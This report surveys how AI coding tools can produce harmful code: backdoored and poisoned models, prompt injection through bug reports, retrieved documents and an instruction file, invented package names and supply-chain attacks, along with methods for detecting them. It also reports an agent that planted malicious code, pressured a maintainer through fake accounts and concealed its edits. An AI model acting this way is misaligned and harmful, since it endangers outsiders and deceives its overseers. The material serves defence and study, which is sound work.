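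AISLE sells a security platform that can run on open-weight models and is developing ways to detect tampered ones, so it benefits if customers worry about tampering. The central result is still believable, because it agrees with what Schuster's team found six years ago on much weaker models. Mada's claim that the same techniques would work on "virtually any model" is less well supported. The techniques require access to a model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Souly's team did, but this creates a separate version for that customer and leaves the model everyone else uses unchanged.

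### Worse code for some customers, without proof of intent

The researchers in these experiments knew about the backdoor because they had planted it. A model that writes worse code under some condition is harder to interpret when nobody outside the company knows why.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned certain politically sensitive topics. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, which was irrelevant to the task. It used 121 descriptions and ran each combination five times. With no customer mentioned, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike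 describes this as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is about eight percentage points in absolute terms.

That one comparison is weak evidence. With 250 answers per description, a difference of eight points is only slightly more than two standard errors, and among 120 comparisons with the baseline, one or two increases that large would probably occur by chance. The overall pattern is more persuasive. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code for several descriptions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive, including mentions of Uyghurs and of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and random variation would be no more likely to affect those topics than others.

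An AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would mostly cancel out in a comparison between customers, unless the customer's name also affected its judgments.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. The model's refusals are consistent with this explanation. Without any external filter, it declined 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task.

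Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, later reported a similar effect in another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which was 19% more likely to write a hackable application for an American defense contractor than for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, altered the model to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. If this is right, the cause lies in the model's parameters, but that doesn't show that anyone intended the effect. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so an independent replication would be valuable.

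The motive makes no difference to the security of the code that the customer in Tibet receives, but it helps predict what the flaws will look like. A deliberate backdoor could be as precise as the one in Mada's experiment and could produce a flaw that the attacker knows how to use. A side effect of political training is more likely to resemble DeepSeek's moderate rise in many kinds of mistakes. For both cases, CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where it will be used, not only on general benchmarks. For example, a team whose code already has the formatting that Tran's group used as a trigger would set off that backdoor in its own tests.

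### Whether this has happened outside the laboratory

There is no publicly known case of a deployed model that was deliberately poisoned to write vulnerable code. Mada says that model poisoning has already happened "in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. Its creators uploaded it to a public site to show that they could publish a model that gives false information. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a real case, but the company that found the problem doubts that it was deliberate.

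The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a planted flaw easily passes for an honest error, and an attacker who chose a narrow trigger would leave few examples to compare. Attackers may also have had little reason to poison a model so far, since they can influence a coding tool without changing its model, for instance through the documents it reads while it works. Security teams at large companies treat the threat as practical. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned models could let an attacker run programs through a coding agent.

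## How else can an attacker make an AI coding tool produce harmful code?

An attacker can tamper with a coding tool's inputs or surrounding software without changing the model's weights. A coding tool reads bug reports, documentation and other people's code, downloads packages, and often runs inside an editor that updates itself. If harmful material gets in at any of these points, even an uncompromised model can write or install harmful code.

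### Misleading bug reports

An automated repair system takes a bug report written in ordinary language and returns a patch, and on a public project anyone can file the report. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, assumed that nobody had tampered with the model and tested what an attacker could achieve with a dishonest bug report. They gave 51 fabricated reports to SWE-agent, a repair system running Claude Sonnet 4, which they picked because it led a public ranking in May 2025. The reports concerned isolated copies of five widely used Python projects, including the web framework Django.

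SWE-agent wrote a patch for all 51 reports, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted. Thirteen of those only wasted computing time and reviewers' attention. The other 33 are more worrying because they came from the 38 reports meant to make a project insecure, for example by leaking secrets from the machines that test new code. Fourteen of those 38 reports tried to get an earlier security fix removed, and 13 succeeded.

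The researchers also tried several defenses, some on the reports before the repair and some on the finished patches.

| Check | Applied to | Caught, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to look for anything suspicious | Report | 24 |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety filter | Report | 5 |
| PromptGuard, Meta's filters for hidden instructions | Report | 3 |
| LlamaGuard, Meta's filters for harmful content | Report | 0 |
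| The project's own tests | Patch | 12 |
| GitHub Copilot's code review | Patch | 30 |
| CodeQL | Patch | 0 |
| o4-mini and Copilot together | Both | 35 |

Copilot's count of 30 overstates its performance, because only one of its security warnings was a high-confidence comment, and a person still had to read the comments and decide whether the patch was malicious. Seven of the 38 reports aimed at making a project insecure got past both o4-mini and Copilot, and five of those seven targeted existing security fixes. Code with a safeguard removed may not contain any pattern that static analysis recognizes, which may help explain CodeQL's count of zero.

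These patches are hard to catch because they match the reports that prompted them, so a reviewer who only compares the two will see no problem. An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the reports and found them plausible at first glance, though they thought a person who looked closely would stop most of them. Attackers can also afford to fail often, since each fabricated report cost about three hundredths of a cent to write. Each repair run cost the project 87 cents on average.

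Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and a newer one might question a request to remove a security fix. Przymus and colleagues tested only one repair model, so their results don't show how much an upgrade would help.

### Poisoned reference material

Before answering, many coding tools search a library of code and documentation and add the closest matches to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model information missing from its training, but the model may also copy flaws in the retrieved text.

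*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) added 85 poisoned entries to a library of 12,053 ordinary ones. The poisoned entries covered ten types of weakness in Java and C, and each related to a task a programmer might request. When the researchers requested those tasks, every poisoned entry appeared among the top three search results. The tool retrieved the poisoned entry and produced code with the intended weakness 80% to 93% of the time, depending on which of three models wrote the code. A defense called CodeGuarder, which adds relevant security advice to the prompt, reduced this to between 40% and 71%.

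The poisoned entries made up 0.7% of the library, but their share matters very little because a search returns only the few closest matches. A single entry can influence its task however large the library is. By comparison, Souly's team needed 250 documents in the initial training just to make a model write gibberish. A poisoned library is much easier to repair than a poisoned model, since deleting the entry ends its influence on new code.

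The success rates apply only once the poisoned entries are in the library. A real attacker would have to publish them somewhere and wait for an organization to collect them. Some of the flaws might also have appeared without the attack, because untampered models often write insecure code. But the main result fits the finding by Sun's team that coding agents often follow insecure code nearby.

Coding agents also read project files that contain instructions for them. In October 2026 the company Forever Security described one found in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary from anoni.net, the file contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious package. Codex follows such files only in folders it treats as trusted, but a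 Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever's own product blocked the package before it was installed. When the researchers found the file, they did not know how it had got there.

This is an example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads as part of its work. A model has no fully reliable way to tell such instructions from its user's.

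### Invented package names

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Almost anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone else to follow the same advice. Security engineers call this attack slopsquatting.

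In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist, whose names an attacker could register. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names in total.

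An attacker can exploit an invented name only if the model produces it again. When the researchers reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns. An attacker could therefore learn which names to register by asking a popular model ordinary programming questions, without any access to its training.

The models in that study are at least two years old, and current ones probably invent fewer package names. An agent that can search a registry may also correct itself, but only until an attacker registers the invented name. After that, the search succeeds and the package installs. Confirming that a package exists is therefore a poor check, and an organization is safer allowing only packages it has already approved.

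An attacker can also use a package that the model did not invent. Gadey and colleagues cite an earlier attack, ImportSnare, that used poisoned documentation to make coding tools recommend packages the attacker controlled.

### Tampered tools and updates

The best-known recent attack on a trusted software project did not involve AI. It targeted XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer who ran the project to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines through the program that handles remote logins.

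Linux distributors trusted the release archive that Jia Tan had prepared and built the software from it. The archive contained a malicious build script that was missing from the public source code, so someone who read only the public source would not have seen how the attack worked. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack about five weeks later because remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux. Even a correct AI-written patch could end up in a program built with a compromised component like this.

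The attack on Amazon Q in July 2025 was much quicker. Amazon Q is a coding assistant whose extension for Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installations. An access token in the project's build system had broader permissions than it needed, and an outsider used it to add instructions to the extension's official source code. The instructions told the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version four days later as a normal update, because its release process treated everything in its own repository as safe. Outside security researchers alerted the company six days after the release. A syntax error by the attacker had kept the instructions from reaching the agent.

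For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic had not developed this version and that at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to set up remote access. Cursor says the remote access setup would have failed on most machines because it needed an administrator's permission.

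Cursor identified the tampering on the same day, but explaining it took weeks. The copy had appeared under Anthropic's verified account, and one independent researcher initially reported it under the headline "Anthropic hacked", but the fault was not Anthropic's. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the attackers began with a stolen access key for Fireworks AI, one of Cursor's suppliers. The key led them to data from Cursor's internal system, including a credential for the cache that delivers extensions to users. They then put their own copies directly on the cache.

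A customer could have correctly concluded that Anthropic was trustworthy, the account was genuine and the model was sound, but none of those checks covered the file that arrived. Cursor installs extension updates automatically by default, so many users did not have to do anything to receive it. An editor that checked each file against a signature from Anthropic might have rejected the copy, unless the attackers could also replace the signature or the key.

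Neither the Amazon Q attack nor the Cursor attack is known to have changed code an assistant wrote. But an attacker who controls a developer's computer can edit any file on it, including a patch that has already passed its tests.

### Harmful code without an attacker

In July 2026 a model submitted malicious code to a real software project, although nobody was known to have poisoned the model and nobody had asked it to attack the project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions occurred in nine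 of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It then created several fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, much as the accounts around Jia Tan had pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. All the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test happened within four days, while the XZ attack took more than two years to prepare.

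The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within its intended limits, but the agent sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone because it assumed a model with safety training would not need that instruction.

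AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious proposal and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers this the common failure in several such incidents in 2026. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer had meanwhile refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

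In a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reports that the model published a malicious package on PyPI and that 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

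These incidents do not fit the usual division between honest error and tampering. The code was harmful by design, but as far as anyone knows, the model designed it that way while trying to finish its task. No one could have predicted this from a clean record of where the model came from.

Choosing a different model might have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

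The low rates may understate the risk. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested, which may have made them behave better. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead overstate the risk, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

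Clear instructions helped but were not fully reliable. In simulated replays of the original incident, the researchers gave Mythos 5 notes with 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and it attacked in every replay. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access and add live monitoring, which can limit the damage whichever model is running.

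### Whether changing the model would help

The table shows when switching to another model is likely to help a team that suspects its coding tool. It includes poisoned models for comparison.

| Route | What people wrongly trusted | Would changing the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | The training data, or whoever published the model | Yes, unless the new model shares the poisoned data or parent |
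| Misleading bug report | The person reporting the bug | Perhaps; Przymus and colleagues tested only one repair model |
| Poisoned reference material | The library that the tool searches | Not much; the attack worked on all three models tested |
| Planted instruction file | A folder that the agent treats as safe | Perhaps, if the new model or its software ignores the file |
| Invented package name | The model's recommendation | Partly; some models invent far fewer names |
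| Tampered component, as in XZ Utils | A maintainer and the release archive | No |
| Instructions added to a tool, as in Amazon Q | The vendor's repository and release process | Perhaps, if the new model refuses the instructions |
| Tampered extension, as in Cursor's marketplace | The system that delivers updates | No; the malicious code runs without the model |
| Model that attacks outsiders to finish a task | The model's own restraint | Probably, though tests may understate the risk in newer models |

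## Can a poisoned model be recognised before it is used?

Buyers can sometimes recognise a poisoned model before they use it. Scanners published in 2026 recognise most of the poisoned models that researchers built to test them, but each scanner depends on assumptions about the attack, and no method can yet show that a model is free of backdoors. A buyer can test what the model writes, inspect its internal calculations, or check where it came from.

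### What a clean test can prove

The simplest check is to give the model many tasks and look for bad output. Suppose the model fails on a fraction *p* of some kind of task. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

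*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%.

In the AISLE experiment, Mada found no marker lines in 328 tasks from outside the Linux kernel, which gives the bound of about 0.9% (3/328). The bound is correct, but it applies only to tasks like those sampled. On kernel files, the same models added the marker every time.

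A random sample would have to be very large to get around this problem. If one in 10,000 of an organization's tasks involved kernel code, it would need to sample about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. A team that tested the model on kernel code would have seen the marker on its first try. Testing on the code that matters most is therefore far more efficient than using a larger random sample, but it would miss some triggers, such as the change of year in *Sleeper Agents*.

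The 3/*n* rule also requires a run with no failures. That was possible with Mada's marker because no legitimate patch would print "Hacked". In a test for real vulnerabilities, a model that writes insecure code by accident 5% of the time would produce about 16 insecure answers in 328 tests, and the tester would have to work out whether any of them was planted.

### Searching for planted flaws from outside

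*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, March 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that looks for planted flaws without needing to know the trigger. CodeScan works because a poisoned model, given the first fragment of the planted code, tends to complete the rest even when the trigger is absent. The scanner is "black-box", meaning that it uses only the model's answers, not its parameters.

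The user names a weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and supplies 20 ordinary pieces of unfinished code in which it could occur. CodeScan adds the same word or fragment to the end of all 20 and has the model continue each one, then repeats this for every entry in a vocabulary. Usually the 20 continuations differ. If many of them have the same structure, ignoring details such as variable names, CodeScan passes the shared code to another model, GPT-5 mini, which checks whether it contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the code it found.

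The last step is necessary because harmless code is repetitive too. A model given the word "month" may list the months in almost any program. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, looks mainly for repetition and wrongly flagged about 70% of the unpoisoned code models.

Yan's team tested CodeScan on 117 models: 84 poisoned models with 7 billion parameters, 27 clean models of the same size, and six larger poisoned models. It flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models and identified the right planted flaw in 81. It also flagged two of the clean models, a false alarm rate of 7.4%, although with so few clean models the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%. An average scan took about an hour.

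False alarms matter a lot if poisoned models are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned. At a false alarm rate of 7.4%, the scanner would flag about 74 clean models along with the poisoned one, so an alarm on its own would be weak evidence of tampering. But an alarm from CodeScan includes the suspicious code, so a person can read it and check whether the model writes it during normal work.

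The scanner's main limitation is that the user has to guess which weakness the attacker chose. Yan's team concentrated on three types of weakness and briefly tested two more, while the CWE catalog has more than 900 entries. CodeScan would probably not flag any of Mada's models, because a line that prints a message is not a vulnerability. The scanner can also miss part of an attack. When the researchers planted three versions of one flaw in a single model, CodeScan found two. That was enough to flag the model, and the version it missed rarely worked.

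The team also tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by using less poisoned data. The scanner recovered the planted flaw even when there was too little poisoned data for the attack to work reliably. This is encouraging, but the researchers made every poisoned model themselves by fine-tuning, and the largest had 34 billion parameters. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the scanner would detect a backdoor that entered a much larger model during its initial training.

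### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even a correct finding of backdoor-like behavior does not prove that someone tampered with the model. In *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues reported that models trained normally on clean data can also have triggers, which they call natural backdoors. For example, if a certain variable name happens to appear mostly in the harmless functions of a training set, a model that learns to detect defects from that data might treat the name as a sign of safety and pass a vulnerable function that contains it.

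Chen's team looked for natural backdoors in 44 scenarios, using six models that ranged from the small CodeBERT to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The tasks included detecting defects and repairing code. Natural backdoors were common, including in the larger models. They were less effective than planted ones but harder to distinguish from normal behavior, because their triggers are ordinary features of code. The researchers traced some of them to biases in the training data. Training a model to unlearn a natural backdoor worked well once the backdoor had been found, but the other defenses they tried gave inconsistent results.

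These models are old, and current ones may depend less on such shortcuts. The finding still complicates any investigation, because an attacker who discovers a natural trigger can exploit it without having touched the model, and even a complete record showing that training was clean would not rule one out. For someone deciding whether to use the model, what caused a trigger matters less than whether it works.

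### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for signs of a backdoor in them before the model writes anything. The simplest tool is a probe, a formula that combines the activations into a single score.

In 2024, Anthropic tried probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. To build one, the researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no", and recorded the difference in its activations. They then scored each new prompt by how far it moved the activations in the same direction. More than 99% of the time, a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt that would not.

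The probe needed no information about the trigger or what the backdoor did, and it found no such difference in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. But the test may have been too easy. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead of the one from their question, the best scored 95.3%, so the backdoor had evidently left a very strong signal. Anthropic warned that this might be a result of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor.

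A probe of this kind also does not help a buyer check a model before using it if the buyer does not know the trigger. The probe can raise an alarm when a dangerous prompt arrives, but the buyer has no such prompt to test the model with. It is therefore more useful as a monitor while the model is running.

A scanner from Microsoft searches for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often wrote out some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and picks out recurring phrases.

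It then puts each phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, the part of the calculation that determines how much each word influences the others. In a poisoned model, the trigger's words mostly influence one another and have little effect on the rest of the prompt. The second sign is that the output becomes more predictable, and the third is that it differs greatly from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior. For code, a candidate counts if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers, as measured by CodeQL.

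The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. In one of those five cases, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Partial or altered triggers often activate a backdoor, so a scanner does not have to recover the exact wording.

The result for insecure code is promising, but it comes from only six models, built from two base models. In the fixed-sentence test, the scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

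The scanner also works only on triggers made of particular words. Mada's models responded to the general character of Linux kernel code, and the models from Tran's team responded to formatting, so neither backdoor has a phrase for the scanner to find. *Sleeper Agents* used a date, which is easier to find because the year appears in the prompt as text. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tests methods for reconstructing triggers that depend on meaning. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

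*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes a method that does not assume a trigger phrase. A clean model is trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect model's normal behavior, which carries over well to new prompts, but not the hidden behavior, because ordinary prompts never set that off. The two models' activations therefore differ sharply when the trigger appears. For one backdoor, whose trigger involved Harry Potter, the difference was 200 standard deviations above normal. Prompts that came close to the trigger without activating the backdoor produced smaller differences, which could guide a search for the trigger.

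This method seems better suited to a trigger such as a project or a topic, but it requires a clean model to start from. The natural choice is the base model that the suspect model was made from. A buyer who does not know the base model, or has reason to distrust it, cannot easily use the method.

All of these methods also need access to the model's parameters or activations, which customers of ChatGPT or Claude do not have. They can instead run an open-weight model as a reviewer and read its activations. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* tested this with five reviewer models on real vulnerabilities that developers had fixed by changing one function. The probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed version in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to approve or reject code, and the probe measures whether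 the code looks vulnerable, not whether the model that wrote it was poisoned.

Companies that train their own models can freely examine their internals, and Anthropic has invested heavily in doing so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method from Anthropic researchers for turning activations into written explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into fully understanding how models work and more into research that can help with safety within about 18 months. That research includes monitors that read a model's activations directly.

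Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to read. Lindsey is mainly concerned with models that misbehave without having been poisoned, so this is not an assessment of backdoor scanners. But few buyers will have better access or more expertise than Anthropic, which is still improving its own tools.

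### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, which changes if even one parameter changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The user's software recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

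In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models. A publisher can sign with its own key or with Sigstore, a service that links the signature to a verified identity, such as a company's account, and records it in a public log. The log helps a company notice if someone else signs a model in its name.

Signing is a good defense against someone who alters a model after its release. If an attacker replaced IBM's Granite model on a download site with a poisoned copy, the copy's hashes would not match the ones IBM signed. The attacker could still produce a valid signature for the copy with a different key, so the user has to check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid.

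The signature also has to cover everything the user loads. In Mada's experiment, the backdoor was entirely in an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves. The base model was clean and would have passed a signature check. Mada therefore advises treating downloaded adapters with the same suspicion as complete models.

A signature cannot show that the training was clean, because the publisher creates it after training. If poisoned documents had entered IBM's training data, or an employee had tampered with the training, IBM would still have signed the model in good faith and every hash would match. Anyone who relies on the signature is relying on the publisher's control of its data and staff.

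Model files can also contain ordinary malware, which runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from poisoning. Conventional malware scanners can look for harmful programs in the files, but they cannot find behavior that the model has learned. Microsoft recommends its own backdoor scanner as only one layer of defense among several.

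### Bills of materials and lineage

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that users can quickly check whether a newly found vulnerable component affects them. A model bill of materials does the same for a model. It can record the base model, datasets, fine-tuning, software involved and file hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, both have fields for models and datasets.

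Such a list is most useful when researchers find that a public dataset contains poisoned files. An organization with good records can then identify every model trained on that dataset within minutes, instead of having to ask each supplier and wait.

The publisher writes the list, and a buyer can rarely verify it from the finished model. Entries can also be accurate but too vague to help. An entry such as "public web pages" would have covered the few hundred poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly's team. Publishers can do better by having the training system record and sign the hash of each dataset as it is used. That would prove which files went into the model, though someone would still have to examine those files for poison.

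Bills of materials can also show how models are related, which is easier to achieve. Product names are a poor guide to this. In 2025 Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, released Foundation-Sec-8B, an open-weight model for security work. Cisco made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on text about security. The model's full name begins with "Llama-3.1", but the short name doesn't show that it is based on Meta's model.

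The Chinese company DeepSeek also built a model on Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it on answers from its own much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. It made other models by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers too. The Cisco model and DeepSeek's Llama model belong to one family because they have the same base, even though their publishers are in different countries and businesses. DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen models are related through R1, although their bases come from different companies.

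Llama 3.1 8B has no known backdoor, but if it had one, both the Cisco and the DeepSeek model could have inherited it, since further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors can also carry over between models that share fine-tuning data or an architecture, and from a parent model to one trained on its outputs. A record that names only the base model would omit some of these connections, so a buyer also needs to know about the fine-tuning data and any parent model.

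A specialist can partly check an open-weight model's stated lineage by comparing its parameters with those of the claimed base model, because fine-tuning usually leaves them close. Customers of a closed product cannot see its parameters, so they have to ask the vendor which base model the product uses, whose outputs it was trained on, and whether the vendor will tell them when either changes.

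## Why can a compromised tool not be trusted to check its own work?

Whatever makes a compromised tool produce bad work can also make it approve that work. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, gave the best-known demonstration long before language models existed. He used a compiler, which translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Few programmers read machine code, so most depend on the compiler to translate faithfully.

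### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes two changes to the Unix C compiler. The first made the compiler recognize the source code of the program that checks passwords at login and add a backdoor when compiling it, so that login accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. With only this change, anyone who glanced through the compiler's source code would have noticed the backdoor, so it would not have stayed hidden for long.

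The second change removed that risk. The C compiler was written in C, so programmers made each new version by compiling its source code with the old version. Thompson made the compiler recognize its own source code too, and insert both changes into the new compiler. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but each new version of the compiler still contained both changes and put the backdoor into every login program it compiled.

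In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system (Cox, 2023, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*). He found the code surprisingly short, at 99 lines plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. When the altered compiler compiled the clean source, it produced another 12,918-byte compiler, and after one more round the old and new copies were identical.

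Engineers commonly test a compiler by having it compile itself and checking that the result stops changing. This test finds many accidental bugs, but *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) points out that a maliciously altered compiler can pass it. Other tools don't help if the attacker has altered them too. Thompson also altered the disassembler, which turns machine code back into something a person can read, so that it hid the attack.

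Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler, and Wheeler writes that the group never detected the attack. Cox compared several retellings and concludes that the group noticed the compiler growing slightly each time it compiled itself, because of a bug, and eventually ended up with a clean version. Thompson recalls that the group broke the attack without finding out what it was. As with XZ Utils, the clue was a side effect rather than anything in the source code.

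Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, a study of the Multics operating system by Karger and Schell (1974). They had noted that recompiling a program removes a backdoor hidden in its machine code, but that a backdoor in the compiler can survive even when the entire system is recompiled. Attackers have since used compilers in real attacks. Wheeler mentions Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that altered installed Delphi compilers so that they infected every program they built.

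### Rebuilding through a second compiler

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Wheeler's reply is a method called diverse double-compiling, which Henry Spencer had suggested in a short post in 1998. Suppose *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source code and *T* is a different compiler. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the result of compiling *s* with compiler *X*. In the simplest case, where *A* is supposed to have compiled itself, the method has three steps:

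1. Compile the source with the second compiler, giving *B* = c(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile the same source again with the result, giving *C* = c(*s*, *B*).
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

*B* will not match *A*, because two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source. But if *A* is uncompromised, both are translations of *s* and must produce the same output from the same input, so *C* should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's attack, *C* will not match *A*, because the attack is not in *s* and *T* did not add it.

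The method requires *T* to give the language features in *s* the same meaning that *A*'s developers intended. The compiler must also be deterministic, producing the same output from the same input. Determinism is harder to achieve than it sounds. Two of Cox's copies differed at first only because the compiler had stored the source file's name in its output, and many build systems store the time or the user's name. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack. The computer that runs the steps and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy.

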